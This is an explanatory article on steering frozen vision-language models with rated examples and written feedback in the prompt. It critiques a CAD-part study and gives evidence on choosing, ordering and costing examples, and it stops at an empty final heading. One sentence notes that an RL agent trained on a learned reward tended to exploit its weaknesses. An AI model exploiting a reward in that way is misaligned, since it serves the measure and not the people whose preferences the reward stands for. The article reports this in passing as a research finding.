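# Steering multimodal models with rated examples and in-context feedback

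## What rated examples and in-context feedback are

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption or answer a question about it. When the output isn't what the user wanted, there are two broad ways to get a better one. Engineers can train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Or the user can leave the weights unchanged and add a judgement to the prompt, the material sent to the model with each request. A model that is steered without changing its weights is called a frozen model.

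A rated example is an input, an output for it and a person's score of that output, all placed in the prompt. In-context feedback is a broader term for any human judgement of an output given in the prompt, whether a number, a choice between two outputs or a written complaint.

In an invented example, a photograph shows an old man mending a fishing net on a quay, with a grey cat beside him. The model's caption reads "A happy fisherman repairs his boat on a beautiful day." A person who sees both the photograph and the caption rates the caption 2 out of 5.

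### How a photograph gets into the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Models that also accept images usually combine a visual encoder, a language model and a connector that joins them, according to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. The connector then converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. In the typical arrangement that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes, the language model receives the image embeddings followed by the instruction embeddings, as one sequence.

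From there on the model does what any language model does. As Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, put it, the only difference is that some of the tokens are vision tokens, and the model writes only text. (Some models have extra layers through which the text draws on the image, a design known as cross-attention, instead of giving the image a place in the sequence. For someone writing a prompt the difference hardly matters.)

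The model receives the photograph as a run of tokens, followed by the words of the caption, the rating "2 out of 5", and the request. The score is text like the rest, so its effect depends on what the model learned in training to do with such text.

The number of tokens a photograph takes up varies by provider. Anthropic's guide to images for the Claude models, *Vision*, counts one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, or 1,296 tokens for a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 for a slightly larger one. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses far fewer. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small cat on the quay may take up only three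 or four tokens, and if it is lost at that stage, ratings can't recover it.

All of this has to fit into the context window, which holds everything the model can draw on while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. Current flagship Claude models have a window of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's reckoning, and a single request can include up to 600 images. At 1,296 tokens each, 600 photographs would fill a little over three quarters of that window, so a person could in principle show the model hundreds of rated captions with their photographs. That many might not help, though, because Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot.

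In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, without any training. The change lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window. If the user starts a new conversation without pasting the rating in again, the model returns to its original behaviour and may well call the next net a boat.

"Learning" may not be the right word for how a model uses examples in its prompt. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the process as activating knowledge that the model already has from its training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which did much to popularise in-context learning, deliberately leaves open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. If models mostly recognise patterns, a few rated examples should easily convey a common taste (plain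 captions, no guessing at moods), but a very peculiar one should be hard to convey.

### Five forms of the same judgement

The person who gave the caption 2 out of 5 could have expressed the same opinion in other ways.

| Form | What the person gives |
|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 5 |
| Preference | "An old man mends a net by the sea" is better than the model's caption |
| Right-or-wrong signal | Wrong |
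| Written comment | "He is mending a net, not a boat. Leave out moods that the picture does not show." |
| Corrected caption | "An old man mends a fishing net on a quay, with a grey cat beside him." |

A score shows how good or bad the rater found the caption. Here, the rater thought it was poor but not hopeless, and worse than another photograph's caption that got a 4. The score doesn't explain why. The rater may have objected to the boat, to "happy", to the missing cat, or to all three. Raters also use the scale differently, so one person's 2 may be another's 3, and a single score means little without other scores from the same person.

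A preference shows the model which output someone likes better, but not how good they think it is. Someone who picks the caption about the net may still find it dull, and would have given it a 3. Preferences are easy to give, though. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips instead of scoring them, because they found comparisons easier for people in some domains and equally useful for learning what people prefer. A compromise is to ask how much better the winner is, as in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The answer captures some of the strength of preference that a simple choice leaves out.

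The right-or-wrong signal works well for questions that have an answer, such as "What is the man mending?" It works poorly for captions because the person has to decide how bad a caption must be to count as wrong, and a caption that deserves a 2 gets the same verdict as one that deserves a 1. A right-or-wrong signal carries at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), as does a choice between two captions. A five-point score carries at most about 2.3 bits. Each of these gives little information about what somebody likes.

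Written comments don't have this limit. A comment can name the fault and also state a rule. *DRESS* (Chen, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), which trained a vision-language model on written feedback, divides comments into critique, which names strengths and weaknesses, and refinement, which gives concrete suggestions for improvement. In the table, the sentence about the net is critique and the one about moods is refinement. Comments cost much more to collect than scores or rankings, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write theirs.

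A corrected caption is the target itself, and it may include things the comment left out, such as the cat in this example. But it doesn't give the reasons for the changes. The model can only compare the two captions and guess whether the person removed "happy" because the man's face doesn't show it or because they dislike adjectives. A user can also combine forms, and a score with a comment seems a sensible default, because the comment gives the reason for the score and the score shows how much the fault mattered.

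### A better caption, or a better next caption

The user may want a revision, which is a new output for the same input, written after feedback on the earlier one. Or the user may want good captions for the next hundred photographs, by the same standard, without having to rate each one. A held-out item is a photograph for which the model has seen no rating or feedback.

A model can revise a caption well without learning the person's standard. In the fisherman example, the comment identifies the object in the man's hands as a net, which is a fact about that particular photograph. The model can replace "boat" with "net" without learning anything about the person's taste, and that fact is useless for the next picture. If the prompt contains the corrected caption, the model can copy it and get a 5.

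The general part of the comment doesn't settle which rule the model is following either. Suppose the model drops "happy" and "beautiful" and the person is delighted. The model may now be avoiding all moods, or only moods that the picture does not show. Both rules lead to the same caption for the man on the quay, so only a held-out item can separate them. If the new photograph shows a girl laughing on a swing, a model following the blanket rule leaves out her joy, while one following the narrower rule, which the person stated, may mention it. If the person had given only a 2 out of 5 instead of the comment, many more rules would fit, including some about length or about cats, and separating those would also require held-out items.

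We also cannot infer from a bad revision that the model failed to learn the preference. A model could learn to prefer plain captions and still mistake the net for a boat when it looks at the photograph again. Its revised caption would be bad, but its captions for other photographs might be fine.

Some studies test a model on new inputs, while others test whether it can revise its earlier answers. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) measured how well a model learns from examples by scoring it on "query" items kept separate from the "support" items in the prompt, so its results are about new inputs. By contrast, *How to Determine the Preferred Image Distribution of a Black-Box Vision-Language Model?* (Asgari Taghanaki, Lambourne and Mongkhounsavath, 2024) tested revision by showing a model expert ratings of its descriptions of machine parts and asking for new descriptions of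 the same parts. Chen and colleagues treat agreement with human preferences and the ability to refine a response in dialogue as separate abilities, and they train the first with critique feedback and the second with refinement feedback.

The usual measures also differ. Revision is measured by the correction rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right after feedback. If the model got 50 questions wrong and corrects 20 of them after feedback, the rate is 40%. The rate leaves out right answers that become wrong after feedback, so on its own it can make a model that changes its answer whenever anyone objects look better than it is. To test whether a standard carries over, one can ask the model to predict the person's scores for new captions and compare the predicted ranking with the person's own. The Spearman correlation between them is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there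 is no relation.

### Where the method comes from

Prompting with examples became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. Brown and colleagues gave the model solved examples followed by a new problem, a method they called few-shot learning. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, because no more would fit in the model's context window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 71.2% with examples.

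GPT-3 took only text. A year later, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder whose output a language model could take in alongside words, without changing the language model's weights. On questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark, the system scored 29.5% with no examples and 38.2% with four. A version trained with every image blacked out also improved, from 26.2% to 33.3%. A large part of the gain was therefore possible without the picture, presumably because the examples show what sort of answer the questions call for. Ratings could improve a model's captions for the same reason.

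Alayrac and colleagues then built Flamingo, a much larger model that takes images and text in any order. With 32 examples, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 67.6% on VQAv2, which they had used during development, and from 31.6% to 49.8% on VizWiz, which they had kept aside. On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in the picture, the same number of examples added only about three points.

The examples in this work were demonstrations, which showed correct answers for the model to imitate and had no scores. With a rated example, such as a caption with a 2 beside it, the model must use the number to decide how far to follow the example and how far to avoid it. Success with demonstrations makes it plausible that rated examples will work, but doesn't show that they will.

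Learning from people's judgements has a separate history, and its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does change the model's weights. To train a captioning model this way, engineers have it write two captions for each of many photographs, and people pick the better one of each pair. The engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate a caption. The captioning model then writes new captions, and the reward model scores them so that people don't have to. A training algorithm shifts the captioning model's weights towards captions with high scores. After training, the standard behind people's choices is part of the weights and applies to every photograph, with no rating in the prompt.

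Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to modern neural networks in 2017, training programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. For each task, people compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People kept making new comparisons during training, which stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

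## From expert ratings to revised descriptions in one complete case

In their 2024 study of machine parts, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues at the design-software company Autodesk used a method they called in-context learning with human feedback. The study is small, and it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones surpassed long ago. But it covers every step from the first picture to the second round of ratings, and the team printed its prompts in full.

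Engineers design mechanical parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores each part as a 3D model. The team took 25 parts from ABC, a large public collection of CAD models. Each part belonged to a larger assembly, as a bearing belongs to a gearbox. GPT-4o had to name the part, describe its shape and explain what it probably does in the assembly.

### Choosing the pictures

GPT-4o takes flat images, so the team had to turn the three-dimensional model into pictures, a step known as rendering. They tried four ways: the part alone, the part in its assembly with its neighbours transparent, the same view slightly closer, and a mix of all three. In each case, GPT-4o received five images from various angles.

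The team had no access to GPT-4o's internal probabilities, so they used the consistency of its answers as a proxy for its confidence. They had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of the request, checked them by hand and collected a description for each. They reasoned that if the model had really recognised a part, rewording the question shouldn't change the answer much.

They measured consistency in six ways. Four of the measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, count the words and phrases that texts share. Cosine similarity compares embeddings of whole descriptions, so two texts with different words can score close to 1 if their meanings are similar. GPT-4o itself also rated how well the descriptions agreed, from 0 to 1.

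| Measure | Alone | In assembly | Closer | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.483 | 0.448 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| BLEU (shared phrases) | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.161 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 0.621 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.631 |
| Average of all six | 0.410 | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.449 |

The mix scored best on five of the six measures and third on cosine similarity. The team chose it because it had the best average. But four of the six measures count shared wording, and the mix's whole lead over the part alone comes from those four. On the other two, the mix lost 0.010 in cosine similarity and gained 0.010 in GPT-4o's judgement, which cancel out. So the mix made the descriptions more alike in wording, but it's hard to conclude anything more from these scores.

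The team acknowledges that consistent descriptions can still be wrong. For example, a model may call a spacer a washer three times in a row. They write that the mix also did best in the expert ratings, but they published no separate ratings for the four kinds of picture.

A better test is to compare the candidate pictures by how well the model's results agree with people's. *ExpConCAD* (2026) did this for a related task, in which a model scores how well a CAD shape matches a text. Annotators rotated each shape on screen and scored it themselves. The model's scores agreed more closely with theirs when it received two informative views instead of the usual three.

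### The ratings and the prompt

A mechanical expert then rated three descriptions of each part, 75 in all, on relevance, accuracy, detail, fluency and overall quality. The team converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5. For relevance and accuracy, the expert first checked whether the name fitted the picture and then whether the text fitted the name. Detail meant that the text gave enough information to imagine the design, and fluency meant grammar and coherence. Overall quality came from the total of the other scores, so it adds little information.

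GPT-4o usually got the rest of the description right when it named the part correctly. If it mistook the part for something else, the details it gave fitted the wrong object, so one mistake could lower several scores.

The revision prompt covered all 25 parts at once. For each part it included five images from the mix and three descriptions, with five scores under each description, for a total of 125 images, 75 descriptions and 375 scores. The instructions were to name each part correctly, describe its shape with reference to particular views, and explain its function. The model was also to keep what had scored well, improve what had scored badly, use all the views and aim for the highest score on every criterion.

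The team had asked for comments where necessary, but the printed prompt has room only for scores. If a description called a spacer a washer, GPT-4o might receive a 2 for accuracy and would have to find the mistake in the kind of picture it had already misread. It also had two other descriptions of the same part, so if one of them said "spacer" and had a 5, the model could adopt that name. This is probably the main way scores without comments could correct a fact, and it fails when all three descriptions share the mistake.

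For sets too large for one prompt, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues propose two variants but report no results for either. In the sliding-window variant, the model works through overlapping batches, for example parts 1 to 10, then 6 to 15, then 11 to 20. In the sequential variant, the model receives the batches one after another and writes all the new descriptions at the end. The sequential variant saves space only if something shorter, such as notes on what the experts liked, replaces the earlier batches. If every batch stays in the conversation, together they take up as much of the context window as one long prompt would.

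Most users won't need either variant now. At 1,000 by 1,000 pixels each, the study's 125 images would fill about a sixth of a current flagship Claude model's context window, and the limit on images per request would allow 120 parts with five images each.

### What the second round of ratings showed

The experts rated the new descriptions on the same five criteria. The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings spread around the average.

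| Criterion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.88 ± 1.34 | 3.96 ± 1.27 | +0.08 |
| Accuracy | 3.98 ± 0.80 | 4.10 ± 0.75 | +0.12 |
| Detail | 4.14 ± 0.69 | 4.16 ± 0.68 | +0.02 |
| Fluency | 4.06 ± 0.75 | 4.10 ± 0.73 | +0.04 |
| Overall quality | 4.07 ± 0.79 | 4.14 ± 0.73 | +0.07 |

All five averages rose slightly. The team doesn't say how many new descriptions there were. If there were again 75, the gain in accuracy is equivalent to nine descriptions going up by one point while the rest stayed the same, and the gain in detail is equivalent to one or two doing so. The first descriptions already averaged about 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The five gains also aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same descriptions.

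Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe the method in their abstract as "significantly enhancing explanation quality", but they report no significance test, so chance could account for the difference. They also don't mention whether the experts knew which descriptions were new. They tested no held-out parts, so even a large gain wouldn't have shown that GPT-4o had learned what the experts value.

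The most serious gap is that nobody asked GPT-4o to revise its descriptions without the ratings, so the study shows that the procedure can be carried out but not that the ratings helped. The revision prompt gave the model three earlier drafts and asked it to refer to particular views, and the original request did neither. A model with the same drafts and instructions but no scores might have done just as well. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes this comparison for text. GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, revised flawed answers to hard prompts, and its revisions dealt with the problem in 54.7% of cases with a user's feedback and 48.5% without it. If GPT-4o behaved similarly, much of an already small gain would have come without the ratings.

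Wrong names may also have a simpler remedy. If the CAD file contains the part's name, adding it to the prompt is surely easier than asking an engineer to rate three guesses. *DreamCAD* (2026) used GPT-5 to caption more than a million CAD models, some of them from ABC, using four views of each. The prompts also included facts from the CAD files, such as the model's name where the file had one, the number of holes and the proportions. The paper reports that this substantially reduced invented details.

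### CAD-VQA, a test made from the best descriptions

The Autodesk team also used the ratings to build a test for other models. They chose 17 parts whose descriptions had excellent ratings, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions based on those descriptions. After cleaning them up, the team had 85 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They named the set CAD-VQA, where VQA stands for visual question answering. One question asks what a washer does in its assembly, and the options include spreading the load of a fastener, serving as a wear surface, and both.

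Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 61% of the 85 CAD-VQA questions correctly, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 54%. Guessing would give 10%. Claude's lead is about six questions, and it may have had an advantage because it wrote them. GPT-4o's score is more surprising because the questions came from its own best descriptions. Either it couldn't reliably repeat what it had once got right, or some of the questions have doubtful answers. The team describes a gap between the models and human experts but gives no score for humans. It also reports no runs with ratings in the prompt, so the CAD-VQA results don't show whether ratings help.

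Much larger sets now exist. *MechVQA* has 21,000 questions on 3,300 images of mechanical drawings. The question set in *UniCAD* (2026) is partly automatic, like CAD-VQA, but its makers compared 500 of the model's answers with human ones and found over 92% agreement. (CAD-VQA-4k, from *IndustryForge-27B* (2026), is a separate set of training data, despite the name.)

### Larger and later studies

There seems to be no published replication of the Autodesk study as of October 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on CAD images. In *Blueprint2CAD* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether a drawing and a rendering showed the same part. But those models worked with fixed prompts and no examples, so the test doesn't show whether they would use ratings better than GPT-4o did.

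The nearest larger study, Fujitsu's *Error Notebook-Guided, Training-Free Part Retrieval in 3D CAD Assemblies via Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and Tan, 2025), used 752 assemblies of 2 to 249 parts. A model first described every part. It was then given a sentence about how two parts fit together and had to pick those two from the list. The researchers collected its attempts, gave it the right answers and had it rewrite its reasoning by keeping the steps up to the first mistake, pointing out the mistake and continuing correctly. These corrected attempts went into an "error notebook". For each new problem, the model received the two entries with the most similar specifications, excluding any entry for the problem itself.

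GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 65.1% on the problems that human annotators had screened for ambiguity. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 54.0% to 59.5%. Liu and colleagues also ran the kinds of comparison that the Autodesk study lacks. Two ordinary examples written by GPT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 37.7%. Asking it five times and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy to 54.8%, well below the 65.1% it reached with the notebook.

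This is much stronger evidence that a frozen model can apply lessons from past mistakes in a technical field to problems other than the ones corrected. But it doesn't show that ratings would have the same effect, because the notebook relies on known right answers, and the annotators only removed ambiguous problems and didn't score the model's outputs. A corrected attempt includes the right answer and shows where the reasoning went wrong, information that a rating such as 2 out of 5 doesn't provide.

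A newer model may also have less to gain. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers put written feedback into the prompt of a model that scores texts. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this closed about a third of the performance gap they were targeting. With Anthropic's stronger Haiku 4.5, it generally did no better than a good prompt without the feedback. This is only weak evidence here, because the expert feedback came from a language model and the task involved no images.

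### Designing the rating form

Anyone who repeats the exercise has to decide what to ask the raters. Ratings on separate criteria can show the model where a fault lies, unlike a single score. In *FINEST* (2026), GPT-4o revised answers to sensitive questions, using either scores for content, logic and appropriateness or a list of marked errors. The scores gave the best results overall. However, the researchers measured success mainly with the same kinds of scores and error counts used as feedback, which may have favoured the method.

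Rating an output on several criteria is useful only if it can do well on one and badly on another. In the Autodesk study, relevance and accuracy both depended first on the part's name, so a wrong name would often lower both scores. The form used to collect the human ratings in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) separates its criteria better. Blind, low-vision and sighted people judged whether an image description included the relevant details and, separately, whether it avoided irrelevant ones, given the article around the image. A rambling description could score high on the first and low on the second, and a model could learn from that difference to cut irrelevant details. A sensible form for mechanical parts might have raters check the name, and write in the correct one if needed, before giving scores.

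That space holds a short comment. Comments seem most valuable for facts that the model can't work out from the scores, but raters are more likely to skip them than any other part of the form. Asking for one line on the worst fault is probably a fair compromise, as long as that line goes into the prompt.

The number of raters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to match one person's taste, adding a second rater makes that taste harder to identify. When several people rate the same items, their disagreements reveal unclear criteria, and averaging reduces the effect of one harsh rater. In *VQA support to Arabic Language Learning Educational Tool* (2025), four native experts assessed 844 model-written image descriptions on criteria that included completeness and fit with the learner's goals. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues refer to one expert in some places and several in others, and give no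 figure for agreement.

More detailed forms of feedback take more effort. The best measurements of this come from Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They recruited 149 people, mostly young adults who took part for extra credit, and analysed the results of 136. Each person had 30 minutes to check the descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Half the descriptions contained errors. One group answered yes or no, one marked the wrong words, one marked and replaced them, and one wrote freely.

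Shahriari and colleagues scored feedback by the share of a description's parts that it handled correctly, either by keeping what was right or by fixing what was wrong. For example, "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four parts: the person, the action, the clothes and the place. Feedback that handled three of them correctly scored 0.75. Yes-or-no feedback could score only 0 or 1, while typed feedback could score above 1 by adding correct details. They acknowledge that this somewhat favours the richer methods.

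Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words, and the two methods that involved typing took the longest. Free text had the highest quality over the whole session, but in the last quarter, after 75 clips, it fell below marking and replacing words. People were typing faster by then and apparently taking less care. Marking and replacing words held up better, perhaps because both direct attention to each word in turn.

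Shahriari and colleagues also trained two video models on the feedback. When the feedback was used as people had entered it, free text gave the best accuracy, 90% for one model and 75% for the other. Yes-or-no answers gave 80% and 65% but took people far less time. We can learn little about prompting from these results because the training changed the models' weights. The test used only 10 clips. The standard prompt also contained the viewer's feedback, so a model may have got some answers right by reading the verdict there instead of checking the video.

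When an expert already knows what the text should say, editing it may be less tiring than explaining the problem. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), 15 experts worked on summaries of scientific papers in 90-minute sessions and reported less fatigue when they edited the model's text directly than when they wrote instructions for the model. For a set like Autodesk's, with 75 descriptions and five scores for each, it would help to split the work into several sittings and shuffle the order, so that the ratings an expert gives when tired don't all fall on the same parts.

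## Choosing and arranging rated examples in the prompt

The Autodesk prompt included every rated description and asked for new descriptions of the same parts, so there was little to choose. Most users face a harder choice. For example, someone who has rated 200 captions over several months and now wants a good caption for a new photograph has to decide how many of the old captions to include, which ones, in what order, and whether to include the old photographs too.

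Researchers have tested ways to choose and arrange examples, but hardly ever with ratings. All the image studies below used labelled examples, meaning pictures paired with the right answer, the right category or a caption to imitate. The one study that used preference judgements involved no images. These findings therefore support only reasonable guesses about rated examples, which a model shouldn't always imitate.

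### How many examples

The most recent numbers come from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Many of their images contradict what a model would expect, such as a peacock with three legs, and the questions ask about the odd feature. The models received up to 32 examples. In all five families that the team compared at around 30 billion parameters, 16 examples helped:

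| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on the odd images from 16 examples but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Examples helped most where the model's defaults led to wrong answers, which is encouraging for a rater whose taste differs from those defaults. But these examples directed the model to something that can be checked in the picture, unlike a person's taste.

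Smaller models seem to benefit less from long prompts. In *Make LVLMs Focus*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions about images. With eight examples, the models averaged 58.1%. Judging from the gains the team reports for its own method, described below, the unmodified models would have averaged only about 59% with 16 examples.

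More examples can also do harm. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues measured how often captions by Idefics-9b, an older open model, named objects that weren't in the picture. When the number of examples increased from 16 to 32, one of the two measures of invented objects rose from 7.7 to 16.8 and the other from 5.6 to 9.8. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned hardly changed.

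Eight to 16 examples is a sensible place to start. Current context windows allow hundreds. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) explored long prompts with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but newer models have replaced both. A user with hundreds of rated examples should compare a short prompt with a long one on held-out items before paying for the long one.

### What 125 images cost

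Anthropic counts an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as 1,296 tokens. At that rate, the 125 images in a prompt like Autodesk's would use 125 × 1,296 = 162,000 tokens. If each of the 75 descriptions takes 200 tokens (an assumption), the text adds 15,000, so the images make up more than 90% of the prompt.

A user who sends the same examples with each of 100 new pictures sends 16.2 million tokens of example images in total. Eight examples with one photograph each would take about 10,400 tokens per request, or roughly a million for all 100.

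Shrinking the pictures saves many tokens. At 500 by 500 pixels, each picture covers 18 × 18 of Anthropic's 28-pixel blocks, or 324 tokens, so all 125 take 40,500. But shrinking may remove the detail the rater complained about. For mechanical parts, it may be better to cut the number of views per part first. One full-size view of each of the 25 parts takes 32,400 tokens.

### Which examples

Wang and colleagues balanced their examples so that each possible answer appeared about equally often where the material allowed. Otherwise, a model can improve just by learning which answer is common. Similarly, if 14 of 16 captions are rated 4, a model can predict 4 every time and seem accurate. A prompt should include low, middling and high scores, even if the rater gave few low ones.

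The usual advice is to choose examples that resemble the new input. A program computes an embedding for each image and retrieves the stored images whose embeddings are closest to the new one's. This takes little compute, but the results are mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared similar examples with random ones on two models. The first two columns give accuracy on questions about images, and the last gives CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions.

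| Model | Examples | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-9b | Random | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| Idefics-9b | Similar | 58.1 | 51.1 | 110.6 |
| Idefics2-8b | Random | 66.2 | 57.7 | 122.5 |
| Idefics2-8b | Similar | 66.4 | 55.7 | 111.4 |

Similar examples improved the older model's results on every task but lowered the newer model's caption score by 11 points. One likely reason for the drop is that the newer model copied captions from the examples. When an example's picture closely resembles the new one, its caption almost fits, so the model can reuse it without checking it closely against the new picture.

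The basis for similarity also matters. In tests by Li and colleagues, choosing examples by image alone averaged 61.3%, against 61.0% for random choice. Matching on both image and question averaged 67.4%, and a trained retriever called TACO averaged 70.2%. All four figures include the team's own improvement to the models. With captions, the request is always the same, so there is no question to match. The nearest equivalent may be the kind of fault. For a wedding photograph, this might mean choosing earlier wedding captions that the rater marked down for gushing.

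A more ambitious approach trains the retriever on which examples helped. *GRIP* (Allabadi, Sodano and colleagues, 2026) starts with images with known answers. For each image, a standard encoder finds the nearest neighbours. The vision-language model then answers once without examples and once with each neighbour as its only example. A neighbour counts as helpful if the model answers correctly with it or, for captions, if a small language model scores the new caption higher than the one written without examples. The team then retrains the encoder to place images close to the neighbours that helped and far from those that didn't.

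The motivation for GRIP is a finding that a neighbour's similarity barely predicts its usefulness. Among 16 neighbours, the helpful ones had an average rank of about 8, and chance would give 8.5. The evidence from questions and categories is weaker than it looks, because a neighbour counts as helpful whenever the answer is right, even if the model would have got it right anyway. On an easy image, all 16 neighbours count as helpful, so their average rank is exactly 8.5 however good the ranking is. The captioning result is better evidence because it counts a neighbour as helpful only if it improves the caption, and the average rank there was still about 8.

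GRIP's gains over plain similarity vary by model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75.9% at naming pet breeds with no example, 79.0% with the best of three similarity methods and 83.9% with GRIP. Idefics2-8B rose from 55.0% to 88.1% on the same task with plain similarity, and GRIP added only 0.4 points. The retriever also helped models it hadn't been trained with. GPT-4o scored 79.3% on science questions without an example, 84.8% with a similar one and 85.9% with the better of two GRIP retrievers. On that evidence, a user of a commercial model gets most of the benefit from simple retrieval. But the main comparison leaves out random examples, so some of that benefit may come from having any example.

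Choosing each example separately has another drawback. The examples most similar to the new input also tend to resemble one another, so eight of them may convey little more than two. To address this, *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that learns to choose the whole set together, by trial and error against known answers. Someone with 200 rated captions can get part of the benefit by hand, by picking a few similar examples and making the rest as varied as possible.

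### In what order

A model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens, and it gives some examples more weight than others. Li and colleagues gave two open models three examples, only one of them relevant, and varied the position of the relevant one. The earlier it appeared, the less information flowed from it to the answer, as measured inside the models.

Their remedy, Context-Aware Modulated Attention (CAMA), adjusts attention while the model runs and needs no training. In two early layers, it strengthens attention to the parts of each example's image that are relevant to the example's answer. In several middle layers, it strengthens attention to the examples that most resemble the new question. Both stages boost earlier examples more. With eight examples, the first gets the full boost and the last gets an eighth of it. With eight random examples, CAMA raised accuracy by an average of 2.96 points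 across the four models and seven benchmarks. Removing the extra boost for early examples from either stage lowered accuracy by less than a point on each benchmark reported, so position was probably a small part of the problem.

CAMA needs access to a model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have. Li and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt that anyone can make. Telling the model to study the examples first raised scores by about 0.3 points on average, and drawing a red box around the relevant part of each example image raised them by about 0.7.

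When the model is generating a new caption, it seems wise to put a highly rated example last, because the most recent example may influence the model most. When it is predicting scores, a shuffled order is safer, because if the example scores rise from 1 to 5, the model may continue the upward trend.

### With the pictures or without them

Leaving the images out of the examples would avoid most of the extra computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*. On VQAv2, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with only the text of four examples, and 79.1% with their images as well. The examples made little difference because the model could answer from the new image alone.

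They then built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that are meant to be unsolvable without the example pictures. In one, each picture shows a clock face and the answer is the product of the two numbers that the hands point to. The question doesn't say so, and the model has to work out the rule by comparing the example clocks with their answers. The average scores look very different:

| Model | No examples | Text of four examples | Text and pictures |
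|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Idefics3 | 26.0% | 29.1% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0% | 27.9% | 44.6% |

The same doubt about standard tests led to VL-ICL Bench in 2024. On one part of it, the unmodified models in the CAMA study scored from 16.5% (LLaVA-NeXT) to 62.8% (Qwen2.5-VL) when given eight examples.

Whether rated captions need their images depends on what the rater objected to. If the rater gave low scores for long sentences and flowery adjectives, the captions and scores probably show the model most of what the rater wants. If a caption got a 2 for calling a net a boat, a model that sees only the text might conclude that the rater dislikes mentions of boats.

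The model may not use the pictures even if the prompt includes them. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven models on three captioning benchmarks and found that they relied mainly on the examples' text. One compromise is to replace each old photograph with a sentence that states the one visual fact that explains the score, such as "The man is mending a net; there is no boat." The sentence takes perhaps 15 tokens instead of the photograph's 1,296.

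### Whether the model takes the scores into account

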